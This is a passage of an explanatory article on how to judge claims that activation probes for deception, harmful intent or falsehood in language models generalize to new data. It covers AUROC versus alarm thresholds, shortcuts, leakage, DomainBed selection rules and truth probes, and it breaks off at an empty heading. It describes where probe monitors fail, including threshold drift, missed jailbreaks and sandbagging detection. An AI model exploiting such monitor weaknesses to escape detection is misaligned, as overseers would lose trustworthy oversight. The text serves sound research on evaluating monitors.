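# Standards of evidence for claims that safety probes generalize out of distribution

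## What a safety probe is and what a claim of generalization says

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and outputs a score for a property that matters for safety, such as falsehood, deception or harmful intent. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. The model computes them anyway when it answers a user, so a probe adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than monitors that are themselves medium-sized language models. Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind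 them.

Developers train probes on the data they can get, often purpose-written short prompts or scenarios that push a model to lie, and hope to use the probes on new conversations. They therefore often claim that a probe generalizes out of distribution, meaning that it works on data from a source that wasn't used to build it. These claims vary widely in strength, and evidence for a weak one gives little support to a strong one.

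### Building a linear probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses a method typical of the simplest probes to detect harmful requests. One of the models is Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The training set is XSTest, a public collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, with alarming words in both groups. For example, it pairs a safe prompt about how to kill a Python process with an unsafe one about how to kill a person.

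The model splits each prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for every token through a stack of 32 layers. Tsatsos records the vectors after one layer and averages them over the last eight tokens, a step that practitioners call pooling. Each prompt then corresponds to a single vector x of 4,096 numbers. After rescaling every coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one on the training prompts, Tsatsos fits a logistic regression, which gives each prompt the score

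s(x) = w·x + b

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, w·x is the sum of each coordinate times its weight, and b is an offset. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimize an average over the N training prompts, with yᵢ = +1 for an unsafe prompt and −1 for a safe one:

(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ s(xᵢ)))

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses the same objective. A prompt adds almost nothing to the sum if its score is large and has the right sign, and a lot if its score is large and has the wrong sign. Training changes only w and b, and the language model stays fixed. Because there are fewer prompts than weights, many choices of w fit the training set perfectly, so the builder also penalizes large weights (regularization). Finally, the builder sets a threshold t, and the probe flags a prompt when s(x) > t. The default for logistic regression is t = 0, where the estimated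 probability of "unsafe" is one half.

Another builder could decide differently at every step:

- The training data, and whose labels to trust. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write and label about 8,000 samples.
- The layer. Tsatsos's procedure picked layers from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on which prompts were available for choosing. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 in a larger model, and *Telling FIBS* combines six layers.
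- The token positions and the pooling rule. McKenzie and colleagues compared the mean, the maximum, the last token alone, the maximum of a rolling mean, and two weighted averages.
- The type of classifier: logistic regression, a small neural network, or just the difference between the average activations of the two classes.
- The rescaling, the strength of regularization, the random seed and the point at which training stops.
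- The threshold.

A builder who tries 32 layers, six pooling rules and five regularization strengths gets 960 probes from one dataset. Choosing one of them is model selection, and the data used to choose matter as much as the training data.

### Ranking and alarms

The usual summary of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

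AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of the two examples. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose ten harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and four harmful ones score 9.5, 11, 12 and 13. That makes 40 pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in all but one (9.5 against 10), so the AUROC is 39/40, or 0.975.

This formula has no threshold, but a monitor needs one to raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless examples that score above the threshold. A builder usually chooses a maximum false-alarm rate, often 5% or 1%, and sets the threshold so that only that share of a sample of harmless examples scores above it. The builder then reports the detection rate, which is the share of harmful examples that score above the same threshold. In the example, a maximum false-alarm rate of 10% puts the threshold at 9, and all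 four harmful prompts score above it. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms a day.

A probe with a good AUROC can still catch no attacks at a low false-alarm rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. On Mistral-7B, their probe had an AUROC of 0.968 against one family of attacks. It caught none of them at the threshold for 1% false alarms and 47% at the threshold for 5%. This can happen because AUROC averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate, including rates that no operator would accept. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per task or per occasion for an alarm. Gao points out that if a harmless task offers ten independent occasions for an alarm, each with a 5% chance,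 the chance of at least one false alarm on that task is 40%.

### Domains and shortcuts

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats a domain as a dataset whose examples all come from one probability distribution over inputs and labels. A model is trained on several domains and tested on another that contributed no training data. For a probe, a domain is a dataset, task or setting whose examples share a source and therefore incidental features such as a template, typical length or vocabulary. The source domains are the ones the probe's builder used, and the target domains are the unseen ones to which the claim of generalization applies.

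A probe can rely on a shortcut, an incidental feature that predicts the label in the training datasets but is not the property the probe is meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe for high-stakes conversations flagged a message from someone who had fetched a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not the same message with the word "emergency" removed. Testing on more examples from the training domain will seldom expose a shortcut, because the same feature predicts the label there too.

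In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on a source domain of roleplay scenarios involving deception. Its AUROC was 0.706 and 0.874 on two versions of a simulated insider-trading scenario, and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Probes trained on each target reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore held enough information to score higher on all three targets, and the first probe's lower scores came from the direction w it learned from the roleplay scenarios.

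### What "generalizes" can mean

At least four claims go under the word.

- **New examples from the same dataset.** The builder sets aside a random part of the data and tests on it. This guards against memorization and does almost nothing against shortcuts.
- **A new dataset for the same concept.** Tsatsos trained on XSTest and tested on OR-Bench, a collection of harmful and harmless-but-alarming requests by other authors. The AUROC of the four probes fell from between 0.878 and 0.931 to between 0.669 and 0.840. The XSTest figures already came from types of prompt that the probe had not seen in training, so even that precaution overstated performance on another team's prompts.
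- **A new task or kind of behaviour.** The step from roleplay to sandbagging belongs here. Whether the two share anything inside the model is itself an open question, so failure need not mean that the builder did anything wrong.
- **A new format or length.** Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs had difficulty with the move from short to long inputs. New designs dealt with length, but broad generalization also needed diverse training data.

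A test result supports a claim of generalization only for the kind of change that was tested. For example, a probe may work on another author's short prompts but fail on a long document about the same subject.

Claims also differ in what target data the probe's builder could use. In domain generalization, the builder has none. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the goal as using one or several related domains to learn a model that works on unseen ones. Domain adaptation allows examples from the target during training, usually without labels, as *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines it. Training on the target uses labelled target examples. This is often sensible, and McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes markedly with as few as 32 labelled samples from the intended setting. But the resulting score measures performance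 in a setting the builder already had data from, so it is not evidence that the probe will work in an unknown one.

Labels from the target domain can also influence a probe without being used to fit its weights. In a second experiment, Yoo and Skapars fitted every weight on roleplay data but used labelled target examples to choose which components of the activations the probe could use. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on one insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. They rightly call this an upper bound on transfer, since someone building a probe for an unseen domain would have no labels to guide that choice.

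### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Suppose we apply the probe from the example above to a new domain where every score is three points higher, or three points lower, and keep the threshold at 9.

| Domain | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 to 10 | 9.5, 11, 12, 13 | 0.975 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
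| Target, scores 3 higher | 4 to 13 | 12.5, 14, 15, 16 | 0.975 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
| Target, scores 3 lower | −2 to 7 | 6.5, 8, 9, 10 | 0.975 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 4 |

A new template can easily shift a linear probe's scores without changing its AUROC. If the template adds the same vector v to every activation, every score moves by w·v and the examples stay in the same order.

Real detectors come close to this. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between class averages to detect rule violations in 20 regulatory domains. When a detector from one domain was applied to another, average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. But a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7% in other domains, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports false alarm rates of 27% and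 31% on XSTest's safe prompts for two detectors whose thresholds were set for 5% on another harmless dataset.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for linear probes to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, but measured 12% to 26% on prompts from real users. Part of the gap arose because some of the probes' training prompts came from the same curated collection, so the probes gave that collection unusually low scores. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms back near 5%, but average detection over twelve families of attack fell from 95% to 71% on one model and from 77% to 40% on another. The earlier detection rates had depended on a false-alarm rate well above 5%.

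Scores can also drift downwards. Tsatsos found that a threshold catching 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The ranking also got worse on OR-Bench, so the threshold does not account for the whole loss.

Resetting a probe's threshold takes a reasonable amount of data. If the builder sets it to the highest score among m independent harmless examples, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% with probability at most 0.95 to the power m. Gao notes that it takes 59 examples to bring that probability down to 5%. For a false-alarm limit of 1% instead of 5%, the same calculation gives 299 examples. Both figures assume that the examples come from the domain where the probe will run.

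### Leakage and selection on test data

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches training or selection. The simplest kind is overlap between the training and test examples. One image benchmark creates its domains by rotating handwritten digits to different angles, and the usual version uses the same 1,000 digits in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this a leak of test data, so they use different digits for each domain. The same problem occurs in text when a scenario appears in both the source and target data with the names changed.

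Selection on test data is harder to notice, because no test example enters training. Suppose a builder trains a probe on each of twenty layers, scores them all on the target and reports the best. If every probe has a true AUROC of 0.70 and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best score will average about 0.76. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because neighbouring layers give similar results. Real differences between layers cause a separate problem, because the layer that works best on this target may not work best on the next.

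To measure how much a search over layers can raise AUROC, Sadhu and colleagues ran the same search on random directions as on their detector. The random directions reached 0.714, which is a fairer baseline for the detector's 0.952 than the usual 0.5.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz criticize some papers for not describing how settings were chosen, since the choice may have relied on test data. They describe three selection methods, two of which need only data from the source domains. Tsatsos avoids the problem on XSTest by choosing the layer separately for each held-out group of prompts, using only the other groups.

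### Why monitoring depends on the stronger claims

Claims that a safety probe generalizes matter because labelled examples of the behaviours that most worry safety researchers are scarce before deployment. An operator with a few hundred such examples from real use could train on them and would have little need for claims about unseen domains. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack cases they can confidently label as strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model that lies in a staged scenario may only be playing the part it was given. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might work on the serious cases. They object that nobody can yet test whether they do, and an operator needs that evidence before taking a major step, such as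 pausing deployment, based on a detector's output.

The shortage of real harmful cases makes the detection rate harder to measure than the false-alarm rate. Harmless conversations are plentiful from the first day of use, so an operator can measure the false-alarm rate on live traffic and adjust the threshold. But harmless traffic can't show how many harmful cases the probe misses. Until real cases turn up, the operator has to infer the detection rate from other domains, and that estimate can be trusted only to the extent that the builder kept those domains out of both training and selection.

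## Image classification: how DomainBed set rules for choosing a model without target data

Researchers have studied generalization to unseen domains for longer in image classification than in work on probes. By 2020, they had published more than thirty algorithms meant to generalize to new kinds of images. But they tested these algorithms on different datasets with different networks, and some never described how they chose their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms under identical conditions. They built an open testbed called DomainBed and wrote rules for choosing a model when no data from the target domain is available, a choice that builders of probes also face.

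### The design of the study

The first version of DomainBed, from July 2020, has seven datasets. Two of them modify MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How well colour predicts the label | 3 | 2 | 70,000 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 6 | 10 | 70,000 |
| VLCS | Which photo collection the image comes from | 4 | 5 | 10,729 |
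| PACS | Art, cartoon, photo or sketch | 4 | 7 | 9,991 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product picture or ordinary photo | 4 | 65 | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 4 | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from clip art to quick drawings | 6 | 345 | 586,575 |

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hide one domain, train on the others and test on the hidden one, repeating this until each domain has been hidden once. For each algorithm and hidden domain, they draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that the researcher fixes before training. They repeat everything three times with new random draws so that the error bars include variation from the hyperparameter search, which earlier papers often left out.

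The DomainBed study trained 45,900 networks. Its seven datasets contain 31 domains, and holding out each in turn for nine algorithms, 20 hyperparameter combinations and three repeats requires 16,740 networks. Most of the rest must have been for leave-one-domain-out selection, which needs extra training runs.

### Three ways to choose among twenty combinations

Suppose a dataset has domains A, B, C and D, and D is hidden. The researcher first randomly splits each domain's images into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).

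Training-domain validation trains one network per combination on the large parts of A, B and C. It scores each network on the small parts of the same three domains and keeps the best. This assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions. Some theory supports this approach. The error on a new domain is at most the error on the training domains plus a term that grows with the distance between the distributions, so the bound guarantees very little when they are far apart.

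In leave-one-domain-out selection, the researcher trains three networks per combination, one on B and C, one on A and C, and one on A and B. Each network is scored on the source domain missing from its training, and the three scores are averaged. The researcher picks the combination with the best average and retrains with it on A, B and C together. This takes 60 networks plus the retraining, instead of 20. The method assumes that all the domains, including D, are drawn from one wider population of domains, and that the goal is good average performance over that population.

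Oracle selection trains networks on A, B and C but scores them on the small part of D. The final result comes from the large part of D, so no image is used for both selection and the final result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still don't accept this as a valid way to benchmark, because the selection uses labels from the target. They report it for reference, allowing one score per combination and no picking of the best moment to stop training. The resulting figure can be too high, because the selection has access to the target, or too low, because these limits narrow the search. For the version published at ICLR in 2021, they tried limiting the number of labelled target images instead, but the variance was unacceptably high. Tuning a probe on a few dozen target examples may be unreliable for the same reason.

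They make two recommendations:

1. Whoever proposes an algorithm should specify how to select its settings.
2. Researchers who use oracle selection should label the results as such and state how they limited access to the test domain.

The argument for a specified selection rule is that choosing settings, like fitting weights, requires an assumption about how the target relates to the sources. An algorithm without such a rule is incomplete, because nobody could run it on a domain they had no labels for. Requiring researchers to disclose when they selected a model on target data prevents unfair comparisons between a method tuned on the target and a baseline tuned without it. Yoo and Skapars followed this rule when they called their target-selected probes an upper bound. Access to the target also has to be limited, because a researcher with free use of its labels could train on them.

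### Plain training as the baseline

The simplest of the nine algorithms is empirical risk minimization, or plain training. It pools the examples from all source domains and minimizes the average error, ignoring which domain each example came from. A logistic-regression probe fitted to several datasets at once is trained the same way.

In the July 2020 version, no algorithm beat plain training by more than one point in average accuracy across the seven datasets. Plain training scored 67.0% under training-domain validation, and the best competitor scored 67.2%. The scores were 63.8% and 64.7% under leave-one-domain-out selection, and 68.9% and 69.4% under oracle selection.

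The ICLR version, with fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks, repeats the claim, but its results contain an exception. CORAL, an algorithm that matches the mean and covariance of features across domains, scored 65.0% under leave-one-domain-out selection, against 63.2% for plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over plain training was statistically significant. They also note that such a negative result holds only for the setting they tested, though similar algorithms later failed on prompt-attack probes too.

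The choice of network mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised the accuracy of plain training by 3.7 points. Likewise, a new probe on a large language model may beat an old probe on a small one because of the difference between the models. A fair baseline for a new kind of probe is therefore logistic regression trained on the pooled source data, using the same language model and trying the same number of settings.

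### Colored MNIST and the choice of rule

In Colored MNIST, every digit is red or blue and the task is to predict a binary label. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

When the 10% domain is held out as the target, colour predicts the correct label for 85% of the training images on average. A network that classifies by colour scores 85% in validation and 10% on the target, while one that classifies by shape scores 75% on both. Selecting by training-domain validation therefore means choosing the colour network. When researchers selected settings this way, all nine algorithms scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on the target.

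Invariant risk minimization is an algorithm designed for this situation. It looks for features on which the same linear classifier is the best one in every training domain. Colour fails that test, because its reliability varies. But the strength of the requirement is itself a hyperparameter, and at low strength the algorithm behaves like plain training. The selection rule therefore decides whether the algorithm gets to do its work. These are the average accuracies over the three hidden domains, in percent:

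| Selection rule | Invariant, July 2020 | Plain, July 2020 | Invariant, ICLR 2021 | Plain, ICLR 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 51.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 36.3 | 34.2 | 40.3 | 36.7 |
| Oracle | 70.2 | 58.5 | 67.7 | 57.8 |

In the July 2020 figures, plain training leads by 0.2 points under training-domain validation, while invariant risk minimization leads by 11.7 points under oracle selection. In the ICLR version, invariant risk minimization leads under all three rules. The size of the margin is a more reliable finding than which method leads, because in both versions the margin is at most half a point under training-domain validation and about ten points or more under oracle selection. A paper that gave only the oracle figures would report a large improvement that nobody could obtain without labels from the target.

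The difference between the two algorithms' averages also comes almost entirely from one domain. Under oracle selection in July 2020, both algorithms scored about 73% on two of the domains, but on the domain with reversed colours, invariant risk minimization scored 65.2% and plain training 30.0%. Under training-domain validation, plain training scored 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0% on the three domains, so its average of 52.0% is not close to its score on any of them. A probe with a good average over several held-out datasets may likewise have failed completely on one of them.

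### Why leave-one-domain-out selection did worse

Plain training averaged 63.8% accuracy with leave-one-domain-out selection and 67.0% with training-domain validation, even though leaving a domain out seems closer to testing on an unseen one. Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of that gap. On the other six datasets, leave-one-domain-out accuracy was lower by an average of 0.8 points.

The way Colored MNIST is built suggests an explanation. If the 90% domain is hidden, the 80% and 10% domains remain, and leaving one out for validation means training on a single domain, where colour is the best available clue. A network trained on the 80% domain learns to follow colour and gets 10% right on the other, while one trained on the 10% domain learns to reverse colour and gets 20% right on the 80% domain. The average is 15%, so settings that taught the network nothing would be chosen because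 they score 50%. The ICLR results fit this explanation. With the 90% or the 80% domain hidden, plain training scored 50.0% and 50.1% under leave-one-domain-out selection, but 71.7% and 72.9% under training-domain validation.

The problem is milder on other datasets. Each validation network is trained on one domain fewer than the final network, so the best settings for one may not suit the other. In five of the seven datasets, the average also covers only two or three domains, any of which may be unusual. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoids the method partly because holding out one of only two training domains removes so much training data. *Bayesian Domain Invariant Learning via Posterior Generalization of Parameter Distributions* (2023) recommends at least three training domains and therefore moves its leave-one-domain-out results to an appendix. The number of domains doesn't fully explain the losses,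 since PACS and Office-Home both have three training domains, yet plain training lost 2.4 points on PACS and only 0.2 on Office-Home.

A probe builder with two or three source datasets should therefore not assume that leave-one-domain-out selection is the safer choice. The final test can still hold out whole domains, as DomainBed does under all three selection rules. Leave-one-domain-out selection then takes place among the remaining domains, an arrangement known as nested selection.

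### Rotated MNIST and shared examples

The usual version of Rotated MNIST reuses the same 1,000 digits at all six angles, so a network tested at 75° has already seen every test digit, with its label, at the other five angles. It can answer correctly by recognizing the individual drawing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz avoided this leak by dividing all 70,000 digits among the angles.

Their results don't isolate the effect of the leak. Plain training reached 98.0%, against 97.2% for the best earlier method, but it also had more than ten times as many drawings per domain. Probe builders can easily make the same mistake. If a builder writes 1,000 facts as statements, questions and dialogues, the same facts appear in all three formats. To test on a new format without a leak, the builder has to divide the facts into groups first and then write each group in its own format.

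Rotated MNIST also shows that some held-out domains are easier than others. Plain training scored about 99% on the four middle angles, which have training domains on both sides, but 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°. A held-out text dataset that closely resembles two of the training datasets is a similarly easy test.

DomainBed's procedure doesn't prevent every leak of test information. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that this information can still enter through the hyperparameter search space. For instance, a researcher who knows which layers worked on a target last year may search only those layers this year. The paper recommends testing each trained model on several domains, which makes it harder to fit the search to one of them.

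### Later research on selection signals

The main weakness of training-domain validation, as Colored MNIST shows, is that it rewards any feature that predicts the label in the source domains. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore defends selection on the test domain, arguing that shortcuts often predict better than stable features and that labelling a few target examples is feasible. Where it is, the builder should use the labels, but doing so leaves the claim about unseen domains untested.

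A few target labels may also help less than hoped. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, they don't substantially reduce the amount of source data a learner needs until there are enough to learn from them alone. Real shifts can be easier than the worst case, and McKenzie and colleagues' probes did improve with 32 labelled samples.

*OoD-Bench* selects a model on a validation domain that matches neither the training data nor the test data. A probe builder could do the same by reserving one dataset for validation and keeping all the other sources in training, though the choice of probe would then depend heavily on which dataset was reserved.

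Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no rule based on source data alone can always find the best model. If two models disagree on some input, one possible target domain contains only that input with the first model's label, and another contains only that input with the second's. Each model is right on one target and wrong on the other. The source data are the same in both cases, so no rule can be certain of choosing correctly in both. A selection rule can therefore work only for some kinds of shift, and its user has to assume that the real shift is one of them.

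Liu and colleagues also tested whether calibration could help choose among 51 checkpoints saved during each training run. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Selecting on calibration alone picked the untrained network in about 95% of runs on Office-Home, with an accuracy near 2%. An untrained network is well calibrated because it has little confidence and is rarely right.

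They got better results by first keeping only the stages within half a point of the best source accuracy. On the 360 runs not used to develop the method, this improved the predicted probabilities. Target accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50. Of all 540 runs, 76 lost at least one point.

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, studied the same problem in biology. They trained 48 small networks at a time to predict properties of molecules and proteins, then measured rank transfer, the correlation between the networks' ranking in validation and their ranking on the shifted test data. Rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77 on the molecular tasks, but 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks. Validation can therefore be useless for choosing a model under some shifts even if it helps under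 others.

Their alternative signal, computed from the size of a network's activations on training data, correlated on most tasks with the generalization gap, which is the loss on the shifted data minus the loss on the training data. But the signal did not reliably find the best network. Suppose one network has a training loss of 0.1 and a gap of 0.3, and another has a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1. A signal that tracks the gap perfectly would pick the second network, even though its loss on the shifted data is 0.6 and the first network's is 0.4.

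On one protein task, the signal typically selected networks that gave nearly the same output for every protein, even though it appeared to beat validation in all 20 repetitions. Adding the signal to validation made results significantly worse on the task with a rank transfer of −0.10, where a better rule would have been most useful. Nagarsekar and colleagues advise researchers to report rank transfer, compare any new signal with validation and simple baselines, and check whether the selected models give nearly the same output for every input.

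### From trained networks to probes on frozen activations

The computation needed for leave-one-domain-out selection is much less of a problem for probes. Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) skipped it in *SAND-mask* as too computationally demanding, and *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) notes that recent methods rarely report it. With probes, the builder can save the activations once and fit a new logistic regression in very little time, so computation is no excuse for leaving out nested selection or repeated runs. Faster fitting doesn't fix the shortage of domains, though, which requires new datasets.

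Probes take little compute to fit, which encourages larger searches, and these can widen the gap between results from oracle selection, which uses target data, and results from selection without it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran plain training on PACS with 100 hyperparameter combinations instead of 20. Accuracy barely changed under training-domain validation, from 85.5% to 85.2%, but rose from 86.7% to 88.0% under oracle selection. This is one algorithm on one dataset, but the direction makes sense because more candidates help only if the selection data can be used to identify the ones that suit the target. A search over hundreds of layers and pooling rules gives oracle selection far more options to exploit.

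DomainBed's larger networks could adjust their features during training, whereas a probe can only weight the activations it receives. If the language model doesn't represent a stable feature at the chosen layer, no training algorithm for the probe will create one. Choosing the layer is therefore part of choosing the features, and must be done without target data, just like training the weights. The small networks in Nagarsekar and colleagues' study are a closer match to probes, since they also worked from fixed descriptions of their inputs.

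DomainBed scores networks by accuracy, so its rules don't cover how to set a monitor's alert threshold. For monitoring, a builder has to specify how to choose both the probe and its threshold without using target data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether their datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label some. That objection is weaker for deception or sabotage, where confident labels are scarce.

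Rank transfer is easy to measure with probes. The builder holds out one source dataset, ranks the candidate probes by validation on the other sources, and correlates that ranking with the ranking on the held-out dataset. Repeating this for every source shows whether validation picks good probes across the shifts the builder can observe. If the correlation is near zero, a large search is no better than picking a probe at random. A high correlation is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues' proof still applies to the real target.

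## Truth probes tested on different kinds of true and false statement

A truth probe scores statements as true or false. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether one probe can work on every kind of statement. Truth is convenient for testing claims of generalization because people can label simple statements confidently and write statements in new domains whenever they need them.

### Negated statements

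In an early study, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on a language model's activations for statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and companies, and tested each network on a subject left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this on a larger model with a seventh dataset in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes correctly classified between 69% and 97% of the held-out statements.

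Probes trained only on affirmative statements correctly classified 37% to 41% of negated statements about scientific facts (such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), depending on the layer, and 43% to 56% of negated statements about companies. Guessing would get about 50%. Adding the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements about the other subject, raised accuracy only to 53% to 60% on facts and 57% to 63% on companies.

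The successes in this study are weaker evidence than the failures. For each held-out dataset, Levinstein and Herrmann kept the most accurate of ten probes. The capital cities dataset, which had the highest scores, also overlaps heavily with one of the others. Both problems raise scores, so they can't explain why the probes failed on negation.

Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported much better transfer in *The Geometry of Truth*, using very simple statements and models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on statements comparing numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

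They also proposed that probes have trouble with negation because they can learn to track how closely words are associated instead of whether a statement is true. Pairing closely associated words such as "Paris" and "France" makes an affirmative statement about cities true but a negated one false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gives it was 0.85 for affirmative city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe trained on both kinds can't rely on association, and such probes did transfer better. However, most of the improvement came on another dataset of negated statements, which was less out of distribution once the training data included negation.

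Marks and Tegmark followed several of the rules from image classification. They chose which layer to probe through a causal experiment, without comparing transfer scores. They ran the model on a prompt ending in a false statement about Chicago, replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a true statement about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". They labelled a probe trained on the test set as an oracle. Their baseline probes, trained to separate probable from improbable text, did worse than chance where true statements tended to be improbable.

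They centre their data and fit probes without an offset, which makes their accuracy figures harder to apply to monitoring. If they centre each test set on its own mean, the threshold adapts to every new domain, and a monitor can't centre its data this way until it has data from that domain.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a geometric account of the negation failure. They describe truth with two directions, a general one and one that reverses for negated statements, and report 94% accuracy on simple statements. A short calculation shows how the failure arises. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose an activation is

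x = m + y·g + y·p·q

where m is a constant, g is the general direction, and q is the reversing direction, perpendicular to g. A builder who trains on affirmative statements and takes the difference between the class averages gets w = 2(g + q). On negated statements, the average score of true statements minus that of false ones is then

w · 2(g − q) = 4(|g|² − |q|²)

The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than q, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and gives reversed answers if g is shorter. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves w = 2g.

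All three cases can occur within one model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but high in the middle layers.

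Colored MNIST posed the same problem for image classifiers. A builder who has only affirmative statements and validates on the training domain will see near-perfect scores at both layer 6 and layer 20, and has no reason to prefer the layer that works on negation. A second source domain containing negated statements would reveal the difference if the builder held it out during selection.

### Training on more than forty datasets

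Adding negation to the training data addresses one known shortcut. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to address unknown ones by training on many kinds of task. They first trained a logistic regression on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA examples but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on those eight.

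They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other tasks. These are average accuracies on the eight, in percent:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks only | 69.2 | 70.5 | 64.8 |
| Plus other datasets from the same task | 71.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Plus training examples from the target dataset | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.7 |

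The top row is a real test on unseen domains because Liu, Chen and colleagues tuned the number of attention heads (components inside each layer) and the number of features per head on the training tasks alone. They also report accuracy at a fixed threshold, a stricter measure than AUROC. The variety of training datasets mattered more than the number of examples in each, and ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

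The best probe's gain over asking the model was a modest 5.7 points, though, and part of it may depend on the test tasks. The case for using attention heads instead of whole-layer activations rests on a comparison on those same tasks, where heads did at least 3 points better. The gain over asking the model was only 1.2 points on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 18.0 points on Mistral-7B. On Mistral-7B, however, the probability that the model gave to an answer was a better baseline, and the probe beat it by 12.8 points.

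The bottom row suggests that logistic regression loses ten points without examples from the target, but some of that loss may have little to do with truth. Target examples raised its accuracy by about 21 points on average on the two summarization datasets, compared with 6 on the other six datasets. A GPT model wrote many of the false answers in the collection, and a probe trained on such answers from a particular dataset may learn to recognize their style. The smaller gain for the difference of averages is also hard to interpret, because one more dataset barely changes an average over more than forty.

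### Wagner's test on eighteen datasets

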